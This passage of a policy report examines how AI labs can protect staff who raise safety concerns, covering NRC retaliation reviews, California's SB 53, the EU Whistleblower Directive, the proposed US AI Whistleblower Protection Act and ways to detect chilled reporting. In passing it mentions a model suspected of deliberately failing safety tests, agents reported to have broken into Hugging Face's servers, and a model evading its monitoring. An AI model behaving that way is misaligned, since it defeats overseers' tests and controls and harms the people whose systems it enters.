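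These numbers show that people use the system, but not how many would report without the waiver. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, so the numbers also don't show how many are accurate.

A lab could easily copy the waiver. An employee who accidentally opened a confidential file and reported it within 10 days would face no penalty for a first breach. Jasmine Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. That would qualify, although OpenAI says she had broken its policies more than once. Lemoine would not qualify, because he disclosed company material deliberately.

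Copying NASA's independence would be harder. Removing names from reports protects a pilot, who is one of hundreds of thousands, much better than it protects an engineer who was one of five people running a test. A reporting body shared by several labs would draw on more people, making each reporter harder to identify, and it could warn one lab about a fault found at another. But the labs would have to pay for it and trust it with confidential details of their models.

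### When the person has also broken a rule

The hardest case is when an employee raises a concern and also does something the lab would normally punish. Suppose reviewers reject an engineer's concern, she then emails confidential test results to a university researcher, and her manager proposes dismissing her. If the lab does nothing, other employees may think that reporting a concern lets them ignore the rules. If it dismisses her, they may think it punished her for raising the concern.

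The NRC's guidance suggests that senior managers review a proposed punishment before it takes effect. They ask whether the employee raised a concern, whether the punishment would harm her job, whether the employer knew about the concern, and whether there is evidence that the concern is a reason for the punishment. The guidance is advisory and has no experimental support. It draws on inspections of troubled sites, reviews of successful programmes and discussions with people in the industry.

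The first three answers are clearly yes, so the decision depends on the fourth. The NRC recommends checking whether the proposed punishment is consistent with normal practice, earlier cases and the employee's past appraisals, and whether the manager seems in an unusual hurry. If the last three people who sent out confidential files got written warnings, the lab would need a very good reason to dismiss the engineer. If it had dismissed all three, her dismissal would look much more like ordinary enforcement.

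The NRC treats punishment as retaliation if the concern is any part of the reason, but it says that raising a concern does not make anyone immune from discipline. Comparing the employee's case with earlier ones makes it harder for managers to use a minor breach as an excuse to punish her. It also gives employees who expect discipline less to gain from filing a false report first, as some participants did in the experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues.

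The senior managers then consider how other staff will interpret the decision. The NRC suggests taking precautions when people could see a decision as retaliation, even if it is legitimate. The employer can postpone the punishment while it investigates further, explain the reasons to the employee, tell the workforce as much as privacy allows, and repeat that staff are free to raise concerns. The NRC's 1996 policy, attached to the guidance, also describes a "holding period", in which an employee who alleges retaliation keeps their pay and benefits until someone has reconsidered the case. The holding period is voluntary for both sides.

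If the engineer's pay and benefits cost the lab $50,000 a month, a six-week holding period would cost about $69,000, plus the reviewers' time. The lab could block her access to confidential data during that period. Her colleagues may see the leave itself as a punishment, so the lab would need to tell them, with her agreement, that she was still being paid and that nobody had made a decision.

The lab could tell staff that it dismissed someone for sending confidential test results outside the company, that the person's earlier report played no part, and that a board member reviewed the decision. Employees would then know what to avoid. The explanation would have to be true, and a lawyer should check that it doesn't reveal too much.

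A lab should change one part of the NRC's approach by having a board member or an outside lawyer review the punishment, because the senior managers who would otherwise review it may be the people the engineer criticised. Nuclear employers also know that the NRC can investigate and penalise retaliation, so a lab that copied only the internal review would be under less pressure to conduct it honestly.

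### Two public replies to the same claim

Suppose the engineer who thought the model was deliberately failing tests had gone to the press. An angry company might respond like this:

> A disgruntled engineer with no background in testing has made ridiculous claims about our model. Our experts explained the facts many times, but some people prefer headlines to evidence.

It could instead answer the claim:

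> An engineer told us that our model was deliberately failing safety tests. Two reviewers from outside its team reran 400 tests and found that a software error had cut off the model's answers. The failures stopped when we fixed the error. We will look again if they return, and we are glad the engineer reported them.

The second reply rejects the claim as firmly as the first, but it also shows other engineers that the lab checked the claim and welcomes reports even when they turn out to be wrong. The first gives them no information about the model and suggests that the company may one day describe them the same way. The second takes more work because the lab must have run the tests, and critics can dispute details such as whether 400 tests were enough. The lab should leave out the reply's last clause if it doesn't mean it.

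Google's statement about Lemoine, which appears in Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*, politely wished him well but called his claim "wholly unfounded" without explaining how anyone had tested it. OpenAI accused its three dismissed researchers of a "breach of trust" but, the Associated Press reported, did not say specifically what they had done. Its statement therefore harmed their reputations without giving readers facts to check. Anthropic's chief executive mostly agreed with Coxon's argument, which is closer to the second reply but doesn't show how the company would reject a claim.

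### Colleagues and executives who join in

A careful official reply will do little good if a vice president is joking about the engineer online. The NRC suggests that employers set sanctions for retaliation by peers as well as by managers, and train employees to respect colleagues who raise concerns. It does not discuss social media, but a lab could apply the same principles there by asking staff not to reveal reports they learned about at work and not to ridicule a colleague for making one.

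Executives should follow a stricter rule, because employees may take an executive's joke as the company's opinion and the executive may influence who gets promoted. A lab could reasonably ask its executives not to mock anyone who has raised a concern, including people at other companies, and not to share other people's jokes about them.

A ban on all public comment would go too far, because it would have stopped Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic from saying they agreed with him. Their support probably protected him more than any rule about manners would have.

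Some scientists would object even to the narrower rules, because research depends on people being free to say bluntly that a claim is wrong. Managers could use a rule about tone to protect weak work by someone they favour or to punish critics of the company. Reviewers who worry about seeming unkind might also write rejections so gentle that the engineer doesn't realise the claim has failed.

These are real dangers, but people can criticize evidence without attacking the person who presented it. "These transcripts prove nothing, because the questions told the chatbot what to say" is blunt, and it would have been a strong answer to Lemoine without commenting on his character. One way to check a remark is to remove whatever it says about the person and see whether an argument remains. "Only a fool would believe this" fails that test because it contains only an insult.

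The check doesn't settle every case. Marcus aimed the phrase "nonsense on stilts" at the claim, not at Lemoine, but an engineer with a similar worry could still find it humiliating. Sometimes the person's judgement is the evidence. If an engineer says, "I have tested hundreds of models, and this one frightens me," colleagues need to ask whether that experience is real and relevant, and they may also need to ask whether the engineer has a financial interest in the answer.

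A lab should therefore reserve punishment for clear cases, such as an employee who repeatedly ridicules a named colleague for reporting. After a single cruel joke, a manager could ask the employee to delete it and instead explain what is wrong with the claim. This would leave some unkind remarks unpunished, but staff could still argue freely about whether a warning is right.

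## What the law protects when a concern goes outside the company

An engineer who isn't satisfied with a lab's answer might take the concern to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist. California and the European Union protect employees who turn out to be wrong if their belief was reasonable, and a bill before the US Congress would do the same. Employees are more likely to lose protection because the law doesn't cover the kind of danger they reported, or because they reported it to someone the law doesn't list.

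### California's "reasonable cause to believe"

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It bars these companies from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting certain dangers and violations if the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals one.

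US courts usually judge this kind of belief by asking whether the employee really believed the claim and whether a reasonable person with the same training and information could have believed it. An engineer who misread an ambiguous test result would probably meet both standards, but one who ignored results that plainly contradicted the claim might fail the second, however sincere they were.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of confidence. An engineer who thinks there is a 20% chance that a model will escape control could reasonably believe that a serious risk exists, even if they expect no harm. It is harder to say that an engineer who is 20% sure of a rule violation "believes" it happened. No known court ruling settles how the law applies to such cases.

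Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from model theft. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, points out that the definition could cover everyone who works on information security, or only a small safety team. It excludes contractors, although labs often use them to test models.

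The narrow definition has drawn criticism. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had reduced how many people were eligible and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. An analysis written for the California Legislature described an earlier version as protecting "an employee", without the word "covered". LawAI sees one advantage in the limit because specialists are likely to make better-informed reports. But an engineer on a product team may also find a serious fault, and would have to guess whether a court would consider them covered.

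The danger must be "specific and substantial", threaten public health or safety, and come from a "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

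A fault that might kill 30 people therefore doesn't qualify, and one that might kill hundreds in separate accidents may not either. LawAI worries that the difficulty of estimating such harms will discourage reports. New York's general whistleblower law, by comparison, covers significant harm to even one person.

An older Californian law protects employees outside the covered group. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), explains that this law covers any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to a government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a breach of the framework is a legal violation.

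An engineer might suspect that colleagues cut a safety test short. If the lab's published framework required the full test, any employee in California who reported the suspicion would be protected. Otherwise, the engineer would probably be protected only if they were a covered employee and reasonably believed that the shorter test had created a catastrophic risk.

### What large developers must do with internal reports

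SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report these dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. To use this channel, employees need only believe "in good faith" that the information indicates a problem. But LawAI found that someone who reports a sincere concern without reasonable cause has no retaliation claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them. This gap is riskiest for people with strange-sounding concerns, because a court is more likely to find their belief unreasonable.

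The company must update the person who reported the concern every month on its investigation and response. OpenAI commits to less for safety concerns in its published policy, which sets no deadline for them. The company must show officers and directors the reports and its responses at least once a quarter, but an officer or director accused in a report has no right to see it.

From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must also publish anonymised totals in an annual report to the Legislature and governor. The totals will include only reports from covered employees that the Attorney General has reviewed, so they will leave out concerns that stayed inside a lab.

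An employee who claims retaliation under SB 53 must first show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing anyway. This helps employees in cases like the dismissals at OpenAI, where the two sides gave different explanations. However, the law doesn't protect reports to independent evaluators such as METR.

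When California judges decide whether to temporarily block a punishment, they must consider "the chilling effect on other covered employees", meaning whether the punishment would discourage others from speaking up. A temporary order cannot stop a company from disciplining the employee for unrelated conduct.

According to LawAI, the state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. Employees can also sue for damages, which may deter a large lab more than the fine does.

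### "Reasonable grounds" in the European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, protects people who had "reasonable grounds to believe" their information was true when they reported it, so someone who knowingly lies is not protected. According to its introductory text, an honest mistake does not remove protection, and the person's motives are irrelevant. An engineer who dislikes the head of the testing team can therefore still make a protected report.

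The Directive covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that have happened or are very likely to happen, so an engineer does not have to wait until a dangerous model is on sale. The information must concern a breach of EU law, which since August 2026 has included breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Kodama and Chen note that the protection applies to employees whose contracts fall under EU law, which would exclude most engineers in San Francisco.

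The Directive still leaves a gap in protection for people who report dangers that break no rule, but the AI Act narrows it by requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. An engineer who believes that a lab has ignored such a risk can report the failure to assess it, without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

Reports can go to the European AI Office, which supervises these models and has an online tool for whistleblowers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities and have "reasonable grounds to believe" the information is true. Retaliation under the code includes negative evaluations and a hostile work environment, so the promise could apply to managers who encourage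 colleagues to mock someone.

The Directive also protects some people who go to the press, which is rare in whistleblower law. They must usually report to an authority first, either directly or after reporting internally, and can go public if the authority doesn't take appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. A person can go public immediately if they reasonably believe the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public. They can also skip the authority if reporting to it would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

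An engineer could meet these conditions if a lab was about to release a model that helped people make a biological weapon, but frustration with a slow internal review would not be enough.

### The gap in US federal law

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has instead passed separate laws to protect workers in industries such as nuclear energy and airlines, as Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of public companies that make AI, but Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that their reports must involve securities violations or shareholder fraud.

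An employee who warns about a dangerous model often can't point to a broken law. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) give the example of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers. If an employee had foreseen the attack and warned the government, it is unclear whether federal law would have protected them, because they might have been unable to name a law that OpenAI was breaking. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" without identifying a violation, but the law that lets them do so doesn't cover employees of private companies.

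Employees can also lose protection by telling only their employer. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, reported suspected securities violations to senior managers, and the company dismissed him before he had told the SEC, the US securities regulator. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that he could not use the retaliation protections in the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial law, even if his suspicions were correct, because he had not reported them to the SEC.

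Sarbanes-Oxley does protect internal reports, but it sets a shorter deadline for complaints and offers less back pay. The ruling therefore gives employees with a securities concern a reason to contact the SEC before they tell their company, or at the same time. A lab that wants to hear about problems before the SEC does has to overcome that incentive.

### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

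The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would close much of this gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report conduct they reasonably believe is an AI violation or a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI. It would cover reports to supervisors, regulators, law enforcement and Congress. Employees could not sign these rights away, and those who won a case would get their jobs back and double their lost pay.

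An AI violation could be a breach of federal law or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object to the quoted wording because they expect it to require employees to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and to let companies defend themselves by pointing to almost any response.

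The bill's reasonable-belief standard may reduce this problem, because an employee could be wrong about the company's response and still be protected. But the phrase works poorly for early warnings. An engineer who reports a danger the day they find it has given the company no chance to respond, so there may not yet be a failure for the engineer to report. Removing the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues recommend, would avoid this.

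"Back pay" may not include unvested shares. Median engineering pay at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, and around half of it is in shares. If a court counted only salary, double back pay for a year would roughly equal one year's normal pay. Employees on work visas have another reason to stay silent, since losing their job could mean leaving the country, and the bill does not address this.

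Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the whistleblower bill in May 2025. *The Future of AI Regulation*, Smulison's article for a whistleblower group that supports the bill, describes it and its House companion as pending. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Neither the whistleblower bill nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December 2026.

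A June draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026) contains its own protections for AI whistleblowers. But *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws for three years, which could weaken SB 53. By contrast, none of the three leading bills that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) discussed on 4 December would override stronger state laws.

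### Lemoine's case under these rules

Lemoine made his claim in 2022, before SB 53 and the AI Act existed. Today's rules would apply differently to different parts of his case. The table assumes that each law covered him as an employee and that his beliefs were reasonable.

| What Lemoine did | California | European Union | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told executives that LaMDA was sentient | Not protected | Not protected | Probably not protected |
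| Warned that LaMDA psychoanalysed users | Only if he suspected a legal violation | Possibly, if he suspected a breach of the AI Act | Possibly, if the danger was substantial and specific |
| Gave a senator's office documents alleging religious discrimination | Possibly, as a report of illegal conduct | Probably outside the Directive | Possibly, if the discrimination was related to AI |
| Published the transcript | Not protected | Very unlikely | Not protected |

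The sentience claim fails mainly because, even if LaMDA had been sentient, that alone would not have endangered the public or broken any of these laws. A court might never need to decide whether Lemoine's belief was reasonable. If it did, the leading questions in his transcript and the near-unanimous rejection by experts would count against him.

His accusation of religious discrimination attracted far less attention but had a better legal basis, because employment law already prohibits such discrimination. Publishing the transcript had the weakest legal basis, because neither California's rules nor the federal bill protects disclosures to the public. The EU's exceptions would require both a suspected breach of EU law and a good reason for not waiting for an authority to act.

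A lab can still choose to protect claims that the law doesn't cover. If it waits until the law requires it to act, it will have no reason to treat the next person with an unusual concern better than Google treated Lemoine.

### Why the law does little about ridicule

Whistleblower laws mainly restrict employers because employers control pay, promotion and dismissal, and courts can reverse those decisions or compensate for them. SB 53 prohibits the developer from retaliating. The U.S. Senate bill would prohibit an employer from harassing or blacklisting someone, even after they leave, and defines an employer as someone who pays that person for work. The bill could apply to a former manager who warned other labs not to hire an engineer, but probably not to a lab that rejected the engineer's application after reading about them in a newspaper.

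The EU Directive covers more kinds of retaliation, including ostracism, damage to someone's reputation on social media, and psychiatric or medical referrals. If Lemoine had made a protected report in the EU, a company that suggested mental health leave might have had to show that the report was not the reason. But the Directive applies only to retaliation in a work-related context, so it would not cover ridicule by a columnist or a stranger online.

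Extending these laws to outsiders would be difficult and probably unwise. In the United States, the First Amendment protects people who call a claim ridiculous, and defamation law generally requires a false statement of fact, whereas "nonsense on stilts" is an opinion. A law strong enough to punish that remark could also deter researchers with good reasons to reject a claim from saying so, and their criticism is needed when a claim about an AI model is a false alarm.

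In the threshold model, a law against retaliation lowers the certainty an employee needs before reporting, but it doesn't remove the effect of ridicule. With V at 100, c at 5 and R at 50, an employee needs to be about 37% sure. Suppose 20 of the 50 units in R come from fear of the employer and 30 from fear of ridicule by everyone else. A law that completely prevented retaliation would reduce R to 30 and the threshold to 35/130, or about 27%, so an engineer who was 20% sure would still not report. If the report stayed anonymous and R fell to zero, the threshold would be only 5%.

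Confidentiality may therefore protect employees from ridicule better than the right to sue does. SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel and exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. But the Attorney General may share reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law requires the Attorney General to first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but does not list the risk of exposing the employee.

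## How to tell whether staff have stopped reporting

Suppose a lab received eight safety concerns in the three months before newspapers mocked one of its engineers, and four in the three months after. The lab can't tell from the count alone whether staff noticed fewer problems or noticed just as many and kept quiet. The share of reports that investigators confirm can also mislead, because ridicule raises it by deterring people who are unsure. The lab needs evidence that doesn't depend on anyone choosing to file a report.

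### When more reports are a good sign

Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson found more drug errors in hospital units with better leadership, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper. She had expected fewer. She compared eight units at two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by checking patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential written reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, depending on the unit.

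Edmondson also surveyed the units' nurses, doctors and pharmacists, 159 of whom (55%) replied. Units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

The most likely explanation is that staff in those units were more willing to admit mistakes. Errors that investigators knew of only from voluntary reports correlated with coaching at 0.79. For errors that also appeared in the charts, the correlation was 0.31, which could easily be chance. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the survey, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and this ranking closely matched the error rates in all but one unit. Harvard Magazine quotes a nurse from a punitive unit who said she was made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad", which is close to ridicule.

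With only eight units, one unusual unit could change the results a lot. Edmondson acknowledged that she could not tell how many errors each unit really made, only how many were detected. The correlation between a survey score for willingness to report and detected errors was weaker (0.55) and not statistically significant.

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found a similar pattern across companies in a 2020 study. They had summarised an earlier version in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They measured how actively staff at more than 900 public companies used their internal reporting systems, partly by the number of reports, and compared this with later lawsuits.

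Companies that used their internal reporting systems more by one standard deviation had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, they had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4% less. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average company and one that is more active than five-sixths of the others. Companies with more internal reports did not have more reports to regulators.

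These are associations, and good management could explain both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Companies with more reports were also older and more profitable, and companies with weak governance used their reporting systems less. Lawsuits over harassment or accounting are a poor guide to whether engineers would report a dangerous model. Still, the study gives a lab's directors a reason not to assume that a fall in reports is good news.

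The number of reports can also change for trivial reasons. *The Value & Storytelling of Compliance Data* (Welch and Penman, 2021), a presentation hosted by the hotline company NAVEX, reports that calling the system a "help line" brings in more reports and lowers the share that investigators confirm. A lab that renames its channel the month after an incident would struggle to tell whether the incident or the new name changed its next set of figures.

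### The email that Rodney Rocha did not send

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank at launch and hit the left wing. Engineers who saw film of the launch wanted better images of the wing, which the US military might have been able to take while the shuttle was in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, identified three separate requests for them. NASA's managers did not obtain any images. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

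Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage, had made one of the requests. When he learned that managers would not pursue it, he wrote an email calling the decision wrong and bordering on irresponsible. In it, he cited the posters around NASA that said "If it's not safe, say so." He showed the email to a colleague but never sent it, and later told investigators that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command.

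Managers said afterwards that they had not heard the engineers' concerns, which the board attributed "in part to their not asking or listening". The board also criticised managers for expecting engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA would normally require proof that it was safe.

Rocha deferred to his managers, and there is no sign that he feared ridicule. His case is still useful to a lab because he had already spoken up once. A reporting system would have recorded his first request, but the records would not have shown that he had a stronger warning to give. Before a release, a manager could ask everyone who tested the model what evidence they wanted and did not get, which is a question Rocha could have answered.

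### Chilled work environments at nuclear plants

Before an accident happens, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks for signs that plant staff have stopped raising safety concerns. It defines a chilled environment as one in which employees fear retaliation for raising them. At a healthy plant, employees feel free to take a concern to their managers or to the NRC. The NRC recognises that people may also stay silent because the company is bad at resolving concerns.

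According to the NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), the agency tracks allegations, which are concerns people bring directly to the regulator. It also learns from inspectors' observations, companies' self-assessments, and reviews of plants' employee concerns programmes. Interviews and surveys can provide more evidence. Workers who trust their managers have less reason to go to the regulator, so a rise in allegations can be a bad sign, even though a rise in internal reports is often a good one. A growing share of anonymous reports may also be a sign of distrust.

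When the NRC concludes that a plant has a chilled environment, it can send the company a public letter, often called a chilling effect letter. It sent one in March 2016 about Watts Bar, a Tennessee plant owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company. The letter, *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016), followed months of allegations, inspections and staff interviews. The NRC had concluded that people in the operations department feared retaliation and did not feel that anyone was addressing their concerns. It had found no serious safety violations, but it was concerned that people outside the control room had improperly influenced the operators running the plant.

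The NRC gave TVA 30 days to produce a plan. It asked TVA to:

- keep the plant running acceptably in the meantime
- have people from outside the department assess the problem
- check whether other departments had it too
- explain why earlier efforts to encourage reporting had not worked
- say how it would measure whether the new ones did
- tell the workforce about the letter.

TVA replied in April with 51 corrective actions. Its inspector general hired nuclear consultants to assess the reply. Their report, based on more than 400 interviews and published with TVA OIG's *Request for Final Action* (2017), sharply criticized it. TVA had mostly blamed middle managers' poor communication and employees' mistaken perceptions, and had called the problem a "degraded work environment". The consultants blamed intimidation and retaliation by some of the plant's leaders, several of whom denied that there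 was a problem. TVA questioned the review's methods but generally accepted its recommendations, and said it had already acknowledged management's role.

Several years earlier, in a 2013 survey, Watts Bar had ranked in the bottom tenth of the industry for safety culture and for employees' freedom to raise concerns, and its scores had fallen since 2009. TVA had measured the problem quite well, but the plan it then wrote did not fix it.

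In 2016 the NRC received 34 allegations about Watts Bar, more than about any other US plant. TVA OIG was worried that 16 of them came in the last four months of the year, after TVA had made many of its changes. If allegations had arrived at a constant rate, the chance of at least 16 in those months would have been about 7%, so the increase probably wasn't random, but it is hard to interpret. Workers may have trusted their managers even less than before, or the letter may have shown them that the NRC would listen.

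NRC inspectors reported in autumn 2016 that the operations department at Watts Bar had improved but that other parts of the plant had substantial weaknesses. In March 2017 they reported that TVA had given the NRC inaccurate information and had not carried out a 2009 order meant to prevent retaliation. The NRC issued a second order that year. The Chattanoogan's *NRC Issues TVA Confirmatory Order* reports that TVA had not properly reviewed punishments of staff between November 2014 and August 2016. The Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant* reports that the NRC was still holding public meetings about the plant's progress in October 2018.

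No regulator routinely interviews engineers at AI labs about whether they feel free to speak up, but a lab's board could hire outsiders to do so. The Watts Bar case suggests that these outsiders should report directly to the board, because otherwise the board may hear the results explained by the same managers who frightened staff.

### Asking the same questions every year

For more than a decade, England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried to make it easier for staff to speak up, and it regularly asks them whether it has succeeded. In February 2015 Sir Robert Francis, a barrister, published the Freedom to Speak Up review, which found that many NHS staff who raised concerns had suffered for it. The NHS then required its hospital trusts to appoint Freedom to Speak Up Guardians, whom staff can approach with concerns.

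In the 2024 NHS Staff Survey, about 62% of respondents said they felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, but only about half were confident that their organisation would address it. The share who felt safe to speak up fell from about 66% in 2020 to about 62% in 2021, then barely changed through 2024.

Guardians handled about 7,000 cases in 2017–18 and more than 32,000 in 2023–24. The survey suggests that cases rose because more people had heard of the guardians or had more to complain about, not because NHS staff had become far less afraid.

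Answers also depend on how a question is worded. Just over 70% of respondents in 2024 said they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, noticeably more than said they felt safe raising "anything". People seem more comfortable raising a concern that is obviously part of their job, so a lab should ask separately about concerns that might sound strange.

Only about half of NHS staff answer the survey, and frightened people may be less likely to answer. The NHS still gets more than 700,000 replies, so it can detect small changes. A lab that gets 400 replies has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points and could easily miss a fall from 66% to 62%.

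### A check after a public incident

A lab needs to start measuring before anything goes wrong, because staff can't reliably recall how safe they felt months earlier. If it already has a year of figures when one of its engineers is publicly ridiculed, it can compare reports from before and after by team, seniority and whether they were anonymous. A fall among junior staff who worked near that engineer would be more suspicious than an equal fall across the lab, which might only mean that the lab had released fewer models.

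It helps to look at the number of reports together with the share that are anonymous. In an example from Welch and Penman, a company has 2.5 reports per 100 employees, 59% of them anonymous. One business unit has only 0.5 per 100. Another has 4.3, but 81% are anonymous. Someone should talk to staff in both units, because people in the first may be saying nothing, while people in the second are reporting problems but don't want to be identified.

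The lab could also borrow Edmondson's comparison between patient charts and voluntary reports. An auditor would read a random sample of test records, look for problems that someone should have raised, and check whether anyone did. If the auditor found 20 such problems and staff had reported 12, the reporting rate would be 60%. This rate doesn't automatically fall when there are fewer problems, so a drop in it is better evidence of silence than a drop in the number of reports, although the audit would miss worries that nobody wrote down.

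A survey can ask staff directly, "In the past six months, did you have a safety concern that you told nobody about?" People who say yes should then choose their reasons from a list that includes fear of looking foolish, fear of punishment and doubt that anyone would act, because a lab that asks only about fear could fix the wrong problem.

Surveys can estimate the reporting threshold too. The lab could describe a possible fault and ask employees whether they would report it, telling some to imagine they are 20% sure the fault is real and others 60%. Suppose 70 of 100 people say they would report at 20% confidence before the incident, and 45 of 100 afterwards. That is a drop of 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13, so the threshold has very probably risen. People don't always do what they say they would, but that weakness affects both surveys.

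An outside firm should run the survey and should not publish results for very small teams.

Former employees can say more because they no longer need their manager's approval. An outside interviewer could contact them a few months after they leave and ask what they had noticed but not reported. The lab would have to promise in writing that honest answers would not affect their shares or references. People who leave are often unhappier than those who stay, so the lab can use their answers to identify a problem but not to estimate how common it is.

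A board member could test the reporting channel by asking an auditor to submit ten invented but realistic concerns, some of them odd, and record how long each reply takes and whether reviewers examine the evidence. The auditor should not accuse a real person and should reveal each test before reviewers spend days on it. The auditor could also submit the same evidence twice, once in plain technical language and once with a strange theory attached. If reviewers investigate only the plain version, staff with unusual concerns have good reason to expect a poor response.

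The lab then has to put these results together.

| What the lab finds | Likely explanation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer reports, and more people say they withheld a concern | Staff are staying silent | Unhappy staff were more likely to answer the survey |
| Fewer reports, but audits find a steady reporting rate | There are fewer problems | The most serious worries never reached the records |
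| As many reports, but more of them anonymous | Staff fear being identified | The lab advertised its anonymous hotline |
| Fewer internal reports, and more leaks or reports to regulators | Staff no longer trust managers | A new law made outside reporting easier |

### What small numbers can show

Most labs will have few reports to compare. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026) gives a median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025. At that rate, a lab with 2,000 employees would receive about 33 reports a year, many of them about harassment, expenses and other matters unrelated to AI safety. Even this may be too high, because NAVEX leaves out organisations that received fewer than 10 reports. A team of 50 would average less than one report a year and have a 44% chance of none, so a year without reports would be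 almost no evidence that staff had stopped reporting.

Suppose reports drop from eight to four after an incident. If staff were just as likely to report as before, each of the 12 reports would have an equal chance of coming in the earlier or the later period, like a coin toss. The chance of four or fewer coming in the later period would then be the same as the chance of getting four or fewer heads in 12 tosses, about 19%.

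| Length of each period | Reports before | Reports after | Chance of a fall at least this large if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 | 4 | 19% |
| 6 months | 16 | 8 | 8% |
| 1 year | 32 | 16 | 1.5% |

Reports tend to come in clusters, because one bad test can prompt several people to complain, so large falls happen by chance more often than the table suggests. A lab that compares 20 teams separately should also expect an alarming fall in one of them by chance. But waiting a year for a clearer answer would be unwise if people are withholding concerns about a model the lab plans to release next month.

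Good results from small samples also provide little reassurance. If 10% of departing employees had withheld a serious concern, there would still be a 12% chance that none of the first 20 interviewed had done so. Reviewers who miss a quarter of valid reports would still pass all ten tests about 6% of the time.

However, one detailed account can be enough to act on. A former engineer might say that she saw a model evade its monitoring and told nobody because her team was still laughing about the last person who raised such a concern. The lab would then have a problem whether or not the number of reports had changed, and it should check the model before analyzing the reporting statistics.

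### What outsiders know about AI labs

Nobody outside the labs has published figures that would allow this kind of comparison. California's annual totals will not allow it either, because they leave out concerns that stay inside a company. Outsiders mostly have policies and news reports to examine.

The Future of Life Institute reviewed the public record of reporting culture at AI labs in late 2025. It knew of no new public case of retaliation at Anthropic or OpenAI since its summer review, and it found no public record of any case at the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. The lack of public cases at the two Chinese companies could mean they treat people well, or that nobody there dares to complain or can find a journalist who will listen.

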